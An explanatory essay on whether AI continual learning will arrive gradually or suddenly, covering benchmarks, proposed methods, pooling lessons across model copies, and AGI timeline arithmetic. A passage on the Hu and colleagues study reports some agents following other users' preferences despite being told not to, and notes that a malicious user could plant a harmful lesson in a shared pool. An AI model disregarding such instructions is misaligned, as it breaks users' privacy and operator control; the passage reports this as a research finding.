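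The auditors, Generality Labs, thought the set-up held the agents back. They found the agents' notes full of anecdotes and contradictions, and suggested making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The auditors also proposed more practice, so Epoch AI tried giving agents 18 attempts, but dropped this because the extra attempts made little difference. The agents had apparently done most of their learning by the tenth attempt.

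### From one model generation to the next

If learning on the job is improving gradually, each generation of models should gain more from experience than the one before. Other tests don't show a consistent increase.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench, plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 25.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 19.5% |
| Continual Learning Bench, plain context | Gemini 3 Flash: 16.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6.2% |
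| Continual AutoResearch, search efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 20.9 points | Claude Opus 5: 7.5 points |
| Continual AutoResearch, search efficiency | GPT-5.4: 3.0 points | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.1 points |

Three of these pairs compare models of different sizes, so they are weak evidence about differences between generations. Only the GPT pair is close to a like-for-like comparison, and its 3.1-point difference is smaller than the variation of up to 7.14 points between repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models in Continual Learning Bench were also released within about five months of one another. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI still listed only the original 12 systems, so nobody can yet compare them with Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks.

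*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last two rows. It tested five agents on a series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Agents that kept their history found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led agents without it by an average of 24 points, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse, on average, with their history than without it.

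Most of Sonnet 4.6's gain may have come from starting faster. The efficiency measure counts an agent's score as zero until it submits something, and experience let Sonnet submit its first valid solution 8.6 minutes earlier. If that solution was worth 70 points, the head start alone would add about 20 points (8.6 ÷ 30 × 70). Opus 5 had less to gain if it already submitted its first solution quickly. A falling gain can therefore mean that a model needs less help from experience, which makes trends in this metric hard to interpret.

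ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports a much stronger trend, with learning speed doubling about every three months among frontier models released since September 2025. Its agents worked on each of 134 tasks for at least 12 hours, receiving feedback as they went. However, a more capable model might raise its score sooner without learning more from each piece of feedback, and EdgeBench measures improvement within one long task, not from one job to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that Astra solved unfamiliar interactive puzzles in fewer actions than the human baseline. This is impressive learning within a session, but it doesn't show that Astra would retain any of it for the next one.

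EdgeBench also found that learning looks smooth only in the average. With *t* as the time spent on a task, its average scores closely follow

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + (T/*t*)^β)

where T is the time needed to reach half the ceiling and β sets how steep the curve is. On individual tasks, however, agents often made no progress for hours and then had a breakthrough. A worker's employer might see the same thing in one job while the whole economy saw steady improvement.

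### What the tests can say about the two paths

The results are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the sudden unlock, in which systems gain almost nothing from experience until the decisive advance. A 25% gain is much more than that, and the recent Earthborne Rangers results suggest that better models can also become better learners. I would give those results more weight if they covered more than a few months and the test had stayed the same throughout.

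Someone who expects an unlock could reply that these systems are mostly remembering facts. The clearest gains came in mapping radio channels and forecasting sales, where a list of transmitters or a table of growth rates helps a lot. Most systems improved little at poker, which depends more on judgement. This fits Patel's saxophone example, in which notes help but can't replace practice. Bug fixing fits the explanation less well, because a note about where the code is should have helped, but the gains there were also small.

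None of the tests follows a system for close to six months. Continual Learning Bench has at most 120 problems in a sequence, and even SCLATE's 30 workdays are simulated. Continual Learning Bench also has no human result, so we don't know whether a good employee would gain 40% or 90%. Snorkel AI is working on a human result for some of the tasks.

The largest omission from these tests is weight updates. Asawa and colleagues tested only methods that work through context and notes, and the other tests of frontier models described here were limited in much the same way. A company could have a much better way of writing experience into weights, and these scores wouldn't reflect it until someone tested that system on the same problems.

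## Whether the first working method would be partial or complete

Researchers can already update a model's weights from experience, but not yet reliably over a long series of lessons. Some forecasters expect people to improve these methods until they match human learning. Others think the methods lack something essential, which a new method could supply all at once.

### The precedent of in-context learning

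Patel expects continual learning to develop the way in-context learning did. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. This was remarkable enough to give the paper its title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, but in-context learning still had much room to improve. GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens, compared with one to two million in some current models. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but he said human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

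That would mean 2031 to 2036, which fits the even odds he had given for 2032. He doesn't derive the range, but his comparison gives it some support. More than five years after GPT-3, he still saw plenty of room for models to learn better from context. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, was also slow to spread. Transformer says it interested mostly academics while companies focused on making models bigger. Chatbots now use it whenever they search the web.

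In-context learning improved as companies built larger models and longer context windows, which they wanted to do anyway. Continual learning may not improve in the same way, because a larger model doesn't automatically come with a better rule for updating its weights. But self-distillation worked better in larger models than in small ones, so continual learning may also benefit from scale.

AlphaZero fits Patel's view less well. In 2017 it went from random play to superhuman chess in less than a day, without studying human games. But it followed earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games, and it only had to learn games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

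### Early releases and copying

Competition is another reason Patel expects gradual progress. He thinks one company will release an early version, users will figure out how it works, and other companies will copy it and improve it slightly. He points out that the three leading companies overtake one another every month or so. Earlier advantages that were expected to give one of them a lasting lead, such as data from chatbot users, did little to reduce competition. Reasoning models followed this pattern. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months after o1-preview.

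Copying by rivals affects how long one company stays ahead more than it affects how good the first version is, because a rival might copy a nearly complete method as quickly as a crude one. A better reason to expect a crude first version is that companies can sell one. If a method gets a tenth of the way to human learning and doesn't make the model worse at anything else, a company has little reason to hold it back until it is complete.

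Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Rich Sutton, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that moving to the kind of algorithm he wants will almost certainly make models worse before they get better. He thinks the big AI companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

If Javed is right, steady improvement could look sudden from outside. Suppose a small company's new learner starts a tenth as useful as the best frozen model, and this fraction doubles every year. It reaches 80% after three years and passes the frozen model early in the fourth. Customers who buy only the best model would not notice the new learner until then, so it would look like a breakthrough to them.

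The company could probably sell an early version for tasks that frozen models do poorly. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Such attempts no longer depend on the big companies. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes bets on world models (which predict how an environment will change), pure reinforcement learning, and combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

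### The staged path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, includes both gradual improvement and a breakthrough. According to a reader's comment on Patel's December essay, companies in the scenario make small improvements to existing methods until early 2027, for example by updating their models monthly and then weekly instead of every few months. Later in 2027, with AI speeding up the research, they find a method that is more principled and more like human learning. The reader still expects this sequence but thinks it will take longer.

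More frequent updates mainly shorten the wait before a lesson takes effect. If corrections arrive evenly over time, the average wait for the next update is about two weeks with monthly updates, three and a half days with weekly ones, and two and a half hours with Cursor's five-hour cycle. But updating more often doesn't reduce the number of examples a model needs. If a shared model needs 1,000 examples to learn a lesson and only one firm supplies them, at a rate of ten a week, the model will take almost two years to learn it on any of these schedules.

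Cursor already retrains Composer much more often than once a week, but Composer still doesn't learn a particular firm's habits the way an employee would. So the first stage of the scenario doesn't lead to the second on its own. Companies could retrain their models every hour and still need a separate discovery to make them learn well from a few examples.

### What a frozen model can't imitate

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues in detail that language models lack something essential. He starts with a Deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. Suppose researchers record one as it improves over a million rounds of training on Breakout. They then train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the program's moves from the recording. Finally, they freeze the transformer's weights and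 let it play.

Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving as the original program did. The program improved because its code kept changing its weights, whereas the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the program's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks a transformer could not do this. The only practical way to learn the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm itself.

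Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a completely new field.

He accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning in its context window, so the disagreement is about how many. One commenter says the number of successive learning steps a transformer can perform in a single pass is at most roughly proportional to its number of layers, however long the input. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, far too few to imitate a million updates.

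Another commenter replies that a model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. After 12,500 tokens, Llama would have gone through a million layers in sequence (80 × 12,500). But very little information gets back from the top layer to the bottom one. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits. The top layer's output for that token is 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. The KV cache stores results from earlier passes, but the lower layers have no access to the higher layers' results.

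Byrnes uses a concrete version of his textbook example to show why he thinks written reasoning isn't enough. A model trains on text without any linear algebra, then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model's weights would contain none of these ideas, so it would have to make sense of the textbooks from scratch for every new token. Byrnes expects it to fail at hard questions that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. His opponent thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and look for better ones when those fail, though this might be very inefficient.

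A cheaper test would use game-playing programs. Some papers report that transformers trained on records of another program's learning acquire a general ability to learn. Byrnes suggests cutting off the records well before the other program reaches its best score, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond the best score in those records. One commenter thought a graph in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* already showed such improvement, but later agreed that he had misread it. A clear positive result would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

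Byrnes's argument, even if it is right, applies only to models with frozen weights, so it doesn't rule out self-distillation, which changes the weights. He separately believes that language models left to themselves couldn't invent useful new concepts and train those into their own weights. When a commenter cited a recent success in mathematics as a counterexample, he replied that the system had relied on a proof-checking program, which human mathematicians never needed, but added that time would tell.

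Even if continual learning needs weight updates, the first good method for making them may still be incomplete. Byrnes argues more broadly for sudden progress in *Foom and doom 1*. He expects a new kind of algorithm to need little further work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. A comment on that essay estimates that performing as many operations as a human brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000 now and will cost around $30,000 in five years. At the higher price, $100 million would pay for 500 training experiments of that size. With that many attempts, researchers would probably find flawed versions first. But if one attempt worked very well, a company could immediately run it with far more computing power.

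### Starting again from random weights

Javed calls the gap between current models and continual learning "absolutely" algorithmic, because updating a whole model on one example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting. He counts Cursor's pooled updates as continual learning but thinks they are very inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

Sutton says the forgetting is "totally curable" with two changes to training. One is to give every weight its own step size, which the system would learn during training. If a weight that stores grammar has a step size of 0.0001 and a spare weight has one of 0.1, the same gradient moves the spare weight 1,000 times as far. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would mainly change the few weights that needed to change.

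The other change is continual backpropagation, an algorithm Sutton's group published in *Nature*. Ordinary training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random starting weights. The algorithm keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which of them are useful.

Javed doesn't think a developer could start updating an existing model this way. He would train a new one from scratch, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. This is a clear reason why small improvements to today's models might never produce the missing method. That method may not be entirely new, though, since elastic weight consolidation already does something similar. It estimates each weight's importance instead of learning a step size for it.

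Oak Lab's plan is also gradual. It follows the 12 steps of the Alberta Plan, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2022. Step two is continual learning in deep neural networks, and Sutton hopes to have a much better version of it within a couple of years. The second half is about agents that form their own abstractions and use them to plan. Javed doesn't expect the new approach to match the best existing systems at first. So if the plan succeeds, the first working version would be incomplete.

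### Learning without engineers

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI companies have outsourced learning to human experts. Engineers collect the data, choose the training method and check the results. The paper names three abilities that animals have and AI systems lack: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing.

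It proposes an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls what the other two learn and when. In the invoice example, System A would learn from the firm's old invoices, and System B would prepare new ones and learn from which ones came back with corrections. System M would detect repeated errors in dates and have the other two concentrate on them.

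Each part depends on the others. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs what System A has learned about the world to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to solve this problem by imitating evolution. An outer process would adjust the agents' starting design, and each agent would then learn over a simulated lifetime. Each lifetime would give the outer process only one data point, so they expect to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of data points to learn from, for a total of at least a trillion.

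The three systems depend on each other, so they might achieve very little until all of them worked together. This is a better argument for a sudden unlock than the need for weight updates.

But engineers currently do System M's job, and they can automate it a little at a time. Dupoux and colleagues list existing programs that do parts of it, such as choosing the most informative examples, replaying experiences that the model predicted badly, and setting tasks at the edge of its ability. They also suggest training all three parts together in simple environments and gradually making those environments harder. An AI that could run its own fine-tuning, as Greenblatt suggested for podcasting tasks, would take over more of the engineers' work without a complete new architecture.

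### How much of a new paradigm

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI isn't necessarily far away, even if skeptics are right that language models lack something essential. He thinks the timing depends on how much of a new paradigm AI needs. His list of the discoveries behind today's models includes neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

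The last three gaps between discoveries on the list are seven, five and two years. If continual learning needs one more discovery as important as these, it could plausibly arrive within a decade. But the list is too short and selective to support a precise forecast. Which discoveries mattered became clear only afterwards, recent ones may look more important now than they will later, and the gap before 2010 was 43 years.

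Slow progress so far isn't strong evidence that future progress will be slow either. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. If so, decades of limited progress are weaker evidence of how hard the remaining problems are.

Alexander likens the history of AI to an evolutionary tree, which is a useful way to compare the proposals. Self-distillation branches off very late, since a company can apply it to a finished model. Oak Lab's approach branches off earlier because it needs a new model trained from scratch, but it still uses neural networks and gradients. The architecture that Dupoux and colleagues propose would change more of the training process. A method that branches off earlier generally needs more rebuilding and would take longer to catch up with existing models, although companies could still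 use the same chips and much of the same data.

None of the discoveries on Alexander's list was complete when it arrived. Five years passed between the transformer and widely useful chatbots, and the first reasoning models were only months ahead of the earlier trend. So someone can believe that language models lack something essential and still expect the first version of it to be weak.

### What arrived in 2026

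In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. "Satisfying" could mean many things, so it helps to check the prediction against each of the four arrangements that people call continual learning.

| Arrangement | Example from 2026 | What is still missing |
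|---|---|---|
| Learning within a session | GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzles in fewer actions than the human baseline | Keeping what it learned for the next session |
| Notes or a database outside the model | ChatGPT's stronger memory, which OpenAI began to roll out in June | Evidence that ChatGPT gets better at the user's work as well as knowing more about the user |
| Periodic retraining on usage data | Cursor's Composer | Lessons specific to one user or firm |
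| Weight updates for one user or firm | Models that Engram and Trajectory train on customers' own work | Independent measurements of how much the models improve |

The last row comes closest to an employee who learns the job. Large companies offer something similar. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets customers train LoRA add-ons for Gemini, as Transformer notes. But customers of such services still have to decide what to train on.

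Researchers also published faster ways to store experience. In February, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network writes an add-on for a document almost instantly, without the usual fine-tuning. A commenter cited it to Byrnes as a sign of rapid progress, and he replied that it didn't meet his definition of real continual learning. In October, Google researchers published their method for moving recent experience into the weights during offline phases. Both methods deal more with storing lessons than with working out which ones matter.

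By Patel's standard, Douglas's prediction had not come true by the autumn of 2026. Frontier models still normally had frozen weights after release, and none of the products in the table had shown that it could learn a white-collar job over six months as a person would. By a looser standard, Cursor's system arguably counts as a satisfying solution for a product whose users mostly want the same thing. AI companies may also have better methods that they haven't released.

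Patel's own prediction for 2026, that progress would be real but partial, has been more accurate. It was also much safer, because Cursor was already retraining its Tab model on users' responses three months before he made it. A year of partial products is only weak evidence against a sudden unlock, since people who expect one also expect weak methods until it happens. Several years of steady gains in how well these systems learn a particular firm's work would be much stronger evidence for the gradual path.

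## Whether learning pooled across copies would produce a jump in capability

If one of these methods eventually lets an AI system learn a job about as well as a person does, a developer could run thousands of copies of a model in different offices and combine what they learned into one shared model. That model would draw on the experience of many careers, far more than any person has had, so pooling might turn a modest advance in learning into a large jump in ability.

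### One model in every job

In June 2025, Patel described what he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". His argument comes to this:

1. Copies of one model work in every occupation.
2. Each copy learns on the job the way people do.
3. The developer can merge the copies' lessons into one model.
4. So one model learns to do every job.

Patel thought a model that pooled what its copies learned might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms. The improvement would come from ordinary work such as consulting and bookkeeping, whereas in better-known scenarios for very fast progress, AI systems write the code for their successors or design better chips for them. Patel expected an early version of continual learning to be crude, but he also predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once it really worked. Pooling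 is one way that gradual progress in the technique could produce a jump in value.

Getting copies into every occupation would take time, though. Employers won't put a model into a job until it can do some of the work, and copies can't learn a job they aren't doing. Copies would probably start in programming and similar office work and spread from there, so the improvement could take years even if the learning method appeared suddenly. Patel, however, expects a truly humanlike system to spread quickly, since it could read a company's internal messages in minutes and wouldn't carry the risk of a bad hire.

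The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested a more specific arrangement to Patel, who reports it in his December essay. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil the lessons from all of them in batches. Working in batches would let the developer test the central model before sending out new agents based on it.

### Three thousand lifetimes

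Copies at work would supply the experience. Whether one model could absorb it depends partly on computing power. Greenblatt's estimates, from his comment on Patel's June essay, suggest there is plenty, since one training run could cover about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. He doesn't explain how he got his figure of 3 × 10²³ operations per lifetime, but it matches a brain performing about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years. If the brain's real rate were ten times higher, a training run would still cover about 330 lifetimes.

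A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with the same compute, could therefore spend three lifetimes on each of 1,000 occupations. It wouldn't run out of text. At Patel's figure of 200 million tokens per person by adulthood, 3,300 people take in about 660 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers already use. Records of people doing their jobs are much scarcer, but deployed copies could produce them.

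Greenblatt expects that, on the way to vastly superhuman AI, systems will either learn less from each example than humans do or use more computation than a brain to learn as much. He reasons that human-level sample efficiency with brain-like computation would produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. This is sensible but not a proof, because it assumes that AI won't jump straight to superhuman ability. Someone who shares Byrnes's views could accept the arithmetic and expect exactly that jump.

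An inefficient learning method could also become powerful quickly. If learning from each example took 3,300 times as much computation as it takes a brain, a training run would cover one lifetime of learning. If researchers then cut the computation needed tenfold every year, a run of the same size would cover ten lifetimes after one year, a hundred after two, and 3,300 after about three and a half. No single year would bring an unlock, but the whole change would take less than four years.

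### Merging specialists

Developers already do something like the last step of Millidge's proposal. They train copies of a model separately in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then have these specialists teach a single student model. This works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the student learns from other models, one for each subject. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that use it. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from five specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes one that learned from seven.

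In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained specialist models in mathematics, programming and following instructions from one model with 3 billion weights, then compared ways of combining them. The standard method lost much of what the specialists had learned.

| Way of combining the specialists | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no specialists | 25.7 | 0% |
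| Averaging their weights | 27.9 | 32.9% |
| Standard distillation | 28.1 | 35.6% |
| Adding up their weight changes | 30.5 | 71.7% |
| Balanced distillation | 31.2 | 83.4% |
| Three separate specialists | 32.4 | 100% |

The specialists disagreed strongly on only 0.62% of tokens, and leaving the most disputed tokens out of training made the results worse. Differences in answer length were a bigger problem. Answers to mathematics and programming questions averaged about 10,500 tokens, against 409 for instruction-following, so instruction-following made up a fifth of the questions but only 1% of the training signal. Gao and colleagues fixed most of this by weighting the subjects equally at first, then shifting weight toward those in which the student still had the most to learn.

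*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite imbalance with the same three subjects. Its method gave every answer equal weight regardless of length, and the instruction-following teacher's feedback varied much more than the others'. In one model that feedback supplied 94% of the initial push on the weights, and the students kept little or none of the mathematics specialist's gain. Scaling the feedback down recovered most of the loss. A hive mind would have to balance feedback from hundreds of occupations, and a receptionist's short exchanges might count for almost nothing next to an engineer's week-long projects.

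Specialists in three subjects can be merged into one model without lowering the average score, at least on a small scale. In the same experiments, a model with 9 billion weights averaged 62.6% on six tests after plain fine-tuning on answers the specialists had written. The specialists averaged about 61.8% when each took only the tests in its own subject. This student trained on longer answers than the distilled students did, so the comparison between the methods isn't an equal one.

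Forgetting makes it harder to keep adding to the pool. The *KAT-Coder* report describes a "see-saw effect" in older merging methods, in which improving one subject makes another worse. Training on new teachers can also make the student forget what it already knew. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, NVIDIA counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for everything the specialist teachers don't cover.

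Averaging weights has a deeper limit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from up to nine specialists each and found that the average error closely followed

error = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, A and b are fitted constants, and the floor is the error that remains however many specialists the developer adds. Most of the improvement had arrived by the fifth or sixth. Each specialist's change to the weights has a part it shares with the others and a part of its own, and averaging preserves the shared part while shrinking the rest. If only one copy in a million had learned a lesson, plain averaging would keep a millionth of it. Patel's argument needs a method that preserves what each copy learned separately. Distillation is more promising because it consults each specialist only on its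 own subject, but I know of no published test with even a hundred specialists, let alone a million.

### Lessons that belong to one firm

Mathematics and programming don't conflict much. Two firms' house styles do, as with the order of day and month on invoices.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, deal with this by sharing procedures and keeping preferences private. For example, a shared lesson would be to check which date order the client uses, and the firm's own memory would supply the answer. They tested the idea with notes, not weight updates, on 771 delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users. With one of their four models, agents that learned only from their own user succeeded 26.9% of the time, and sharing procedures raised this to 29.1%. When agents could also look up other users' preferences, success fell to 25.9%. Some agents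 followed those preferences even though the system labelled them as someone else's and told the agents not to follow them.

Bad lessons spread through a pool as easily as good ones. In a separate test of web browsing, Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, and success with shared memory fell by 5.9 percentage points. A malicious user could also plant a harmful lesson.

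Confidentiality is harder to engineer around because the most useful details are often the secret ones. A law firm wouldn't want a rival's AI to know how it values settlements, even in general terms. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a system that strips task details from lessons before agents share them, but it offers no formal guarantee of privacy. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicted that AI companies would pay customers to let models train on their sessions, or withhold the best models from those who refuse. Many firms would probably agree in exchange for a discount, but hospitals, banks and defence contractors might not be allowed to.

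Some knowledge is useful in only one workplace, such as which manager has to approve an unusual expense. Pooling it wouldn't help anyone elsewhere, so it has to stay in local notes or weights. Patel estimates that giving one person a full private copy of the model might take more than 100 times as much computing power per answer. Small add-ons such as LoRA largely avoid this extra computation, if they can hold enough of the knowledge.

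A shared model that pooled learning across copies would learn what accounting jobs have in common, but each firm would still have to teach its own copy the rest. The size of the jump pooling could produce depends on how much of a job is the same across the whole occupation, which nobody seems to have measured.

### The millionth copy

Patel himself gives a reason to expect less from very large numbers of copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would mostly see what the first had already seen. He guesses that the gains might follow a power law. As an illustration, suppose that with N copies

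error = (error with one copy) × N^−0.3

A thousand copies would cut the error to 12.6% of its starting level, two thousand to only 10.2%, and a million to 1.6%. Going from a thousand copies to a million would therefore cut the error about eightfold. That result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.3, which is invented. With an exponent of 0.1, the same increase in copies would only halve the error, and with 0.5 it would cut it about 32-fold.

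If these percentages were the failure rates for each part of the ten-part job, an eightfold cut would raise the share of jobs completed from 26% to 85%.

Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues found that sharing other users' lessons raised agents' success by 4.1 points when the agents had no experience of their own with the websites. The gain fell to 1.3 points when they already had experience with about half the sites, and disappeared when they had experience with nearly all of them. *Synergy* (2026) reports that an agent's gains from accumulated experience came mostly early. However, *Echo* (2026) found no plateau when training on users' corrections grew from 30,000 Python examples to 200,000. The lack of a plateau doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because gains that follow a power law keep shrinking without stopping entirely.

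In some jobs, however, the rare cases matter most. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction turns up in one consultation in a million, and each copy handles 1,000 consultations a year. A human doctor at that rate would probably retire without seeing it. A thousand copies would encounter it about once a year, and a million copies about 1,000 times. In medicine, fraud detection or aviation, even the millionth copy could therefore add useful experience. Training the shared model would still require a way to pick out these cases, since 1,000 examples among a billion consultations would have almost no effect if every consultation were weighted equally.

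### Many slow learners

Pooling might work even if no single copy learned well. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argued this in reply to Patel's December essay. In his proposal, a group of agents learns as a whole by collecting data and training the model they share.

By his numbers, the group would learn surprisingly fast. If a person needs six months to learn a job and the group needs 1,000 times as much experience, the group needs 500 years of it. With 10,000 copies doing that job, it would collect that much in 18 days, finishing about ten times sooner than a person despite being far less efficient. With ten copies in a rare occupation, it would need 50 years.

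The group also has to wait for results. If 10,000 copies each help launch a product and success takes two years to judge, the group learns nothing about success for two years, but then gets 10,000 results at once. Kokotajlo himself makes an exception for war, which the group can't practise by repetition. People can't rehearse a particular war either, so human generals would keep an advantage only as long as they generalised better from history and exercises.

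This version of pooling doesn't require an unlock. It would improve AI first at jobs that many copies do every day and that show results quickly, and much later at jobs that are rare or slow to show results. The change could still feel sudden to people in a common occupation.

### Whether the first company would pull away

If a model learns from its deployed copies, the company with the most copies might improve its model fastest, attract more customers and improve it faster still. In December 2025, Patel didn't expect this. He thought the first version would be weak and rivals would soon copy it, though he granted that a sudden, complete solution would settle the contest. By August 2026, he was predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. He also expected pressure to release models sooner. He noted that Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before selling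 it, and said that in future such a delay would mean four months of lost learning.

He had good reason to change his mind, because rivals can copy a method without getting the experience that went into the leader's model. But the illustrative power law suggests that the head start alone wouldn't last. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of customers and one starts learning four months earlier. After a year it has 12 months of experience to its rival's eight, and its error rate is 11% lower. After three years its error rate is only 3.5% lower. To widen its lead, the company would have to keep gaining customers, and even ten times its rival's experience would only give it half the rival's error rate.

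Patel also expects it to become harder for customers to switch providers. Replacing an AI that has spent months learning a business would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. This would help the leader keep its customers, but it would also make it harder to win the customers it needs from other companies. However, a firm can take its lessons to another provider if they are stored as text, though not if they are in the old provider's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that one agent's stored experience remained useful when an organisation gave it to a different model.

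Rivals may be able to extract some of the pooled experience. Patel wrote in June 2026 that companies can easily extract training data from a competitor's model by querying it, and he thinks this is why openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can buy access to the shared model and record anything it would do for other customers. Lessons that stay in one customer's private weights are safer from this, but they don't improve the leader's model for anyone else.

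## What each path implies for AGI timelines

Forecasters who expect gradual improvement can measure how well AI systems learn on the job each year and extend the trend, while those who expect a sudden unlock can only estimate how likely a breakthrough is in any given year. Both groups might give the same median date for AGI and still disagree about how likely it is to come much earlier or much later.

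### The shape of a forecast

As an invented example, suppose that on the gradual path the best AI system improves a tenth as much as a new employee does over six months in a job, and that this fraction doubles every 18 months. Reaching human level would then take 3.3 doublings, or five years. Suppose also that a forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the doubling time is under a year and the same chance that it is over two years.

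On the other path, suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is 0.9ᵗ, so the median wait is about 6.6 years. If AI systems begin to help with the research and the yearly chance rises to 30% after year three, the chance that it has not arrived by a later year *t* is 0.9³ × 0.7ᵗ⁻³, and the median wait falls to about four years.

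| | Gradual trend | Breakthrough, 10% a year | Breakthrough, 10% a year, then 30% after year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-four chance by | 3.3 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Even chance by | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 4.1 years |
| Three-in-four chance by | 6.6 years | 13.2 years | 6.0 years |
| Still waiting after ten years | Only if each doubling takes over three years | 35% | 6% |

A constant chance of a breakthrough makes very early success slightly more likely than the trend does, but it also makes a long wait much more likely. Help from AI mainly reduces the risk of a long wait. It brings forward the date by which success is 75% likely by seven years, but doesn't change the date by which success is 25% likely.

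The two paths also differ in what forecasters can learn as years pass. After two years on the gradual path, the system would be at 20% of human level if the doubling time were two years and at 40% if it were one, so a forecaster could correct their estimate of the doubling time. On the sudden path, a forecaster certain that the yearly chance of a breakthrough was 10% would learn nothing from two years without one, and the median remaining wait would still be 6.6 years. In practice nobody knows the yearly chance, so each year without a breakthrough is some evidence that it is low. A forecaster who initially thought 5% and 25% equally likely would put the chance of a breakthrough in the first year at 15%. After five years without one, they would put the chance for the next year at about 10%.

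AGI has to wait for whichever necessary ability comes last, so none of this gives a date for AGI. If everything except learning on the job were ready in five years, a constant 10% chance of a breakthrough each year would leave learning still missing at that point in 59% of cases, and the median for AGI would be 6.6 years. With help from AI, learning would still be missing in 36% of cases and the median would be five years, so a faster breakthrough wouldn't bring the median any closer.

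### 2032 or the end of 2028

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds on humanlike learning by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he had even odds on it by the end of 2028. *Perspectives on continual learning* lists both forecasts.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched his own "superhuman coder" milestone, which he expected in early 2028. He called learning their only serious disagreement and traced it to his premise that research speeds up once AI can do the coding, then speeds up again as AI takes over the rest of the work. On that premise, an innovation that seems due in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028.

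Converting the forecasts to yearly chances shows how strong that premise has to be. Patel's forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 10% a year. To give even odds by the end of 2028, that chance would have to jump to about 37% a year in early 2028, as if research had become more than four times as fast. Neither of them did this calculation, but getting from one date to the other requires a speed-up of roughly that size.

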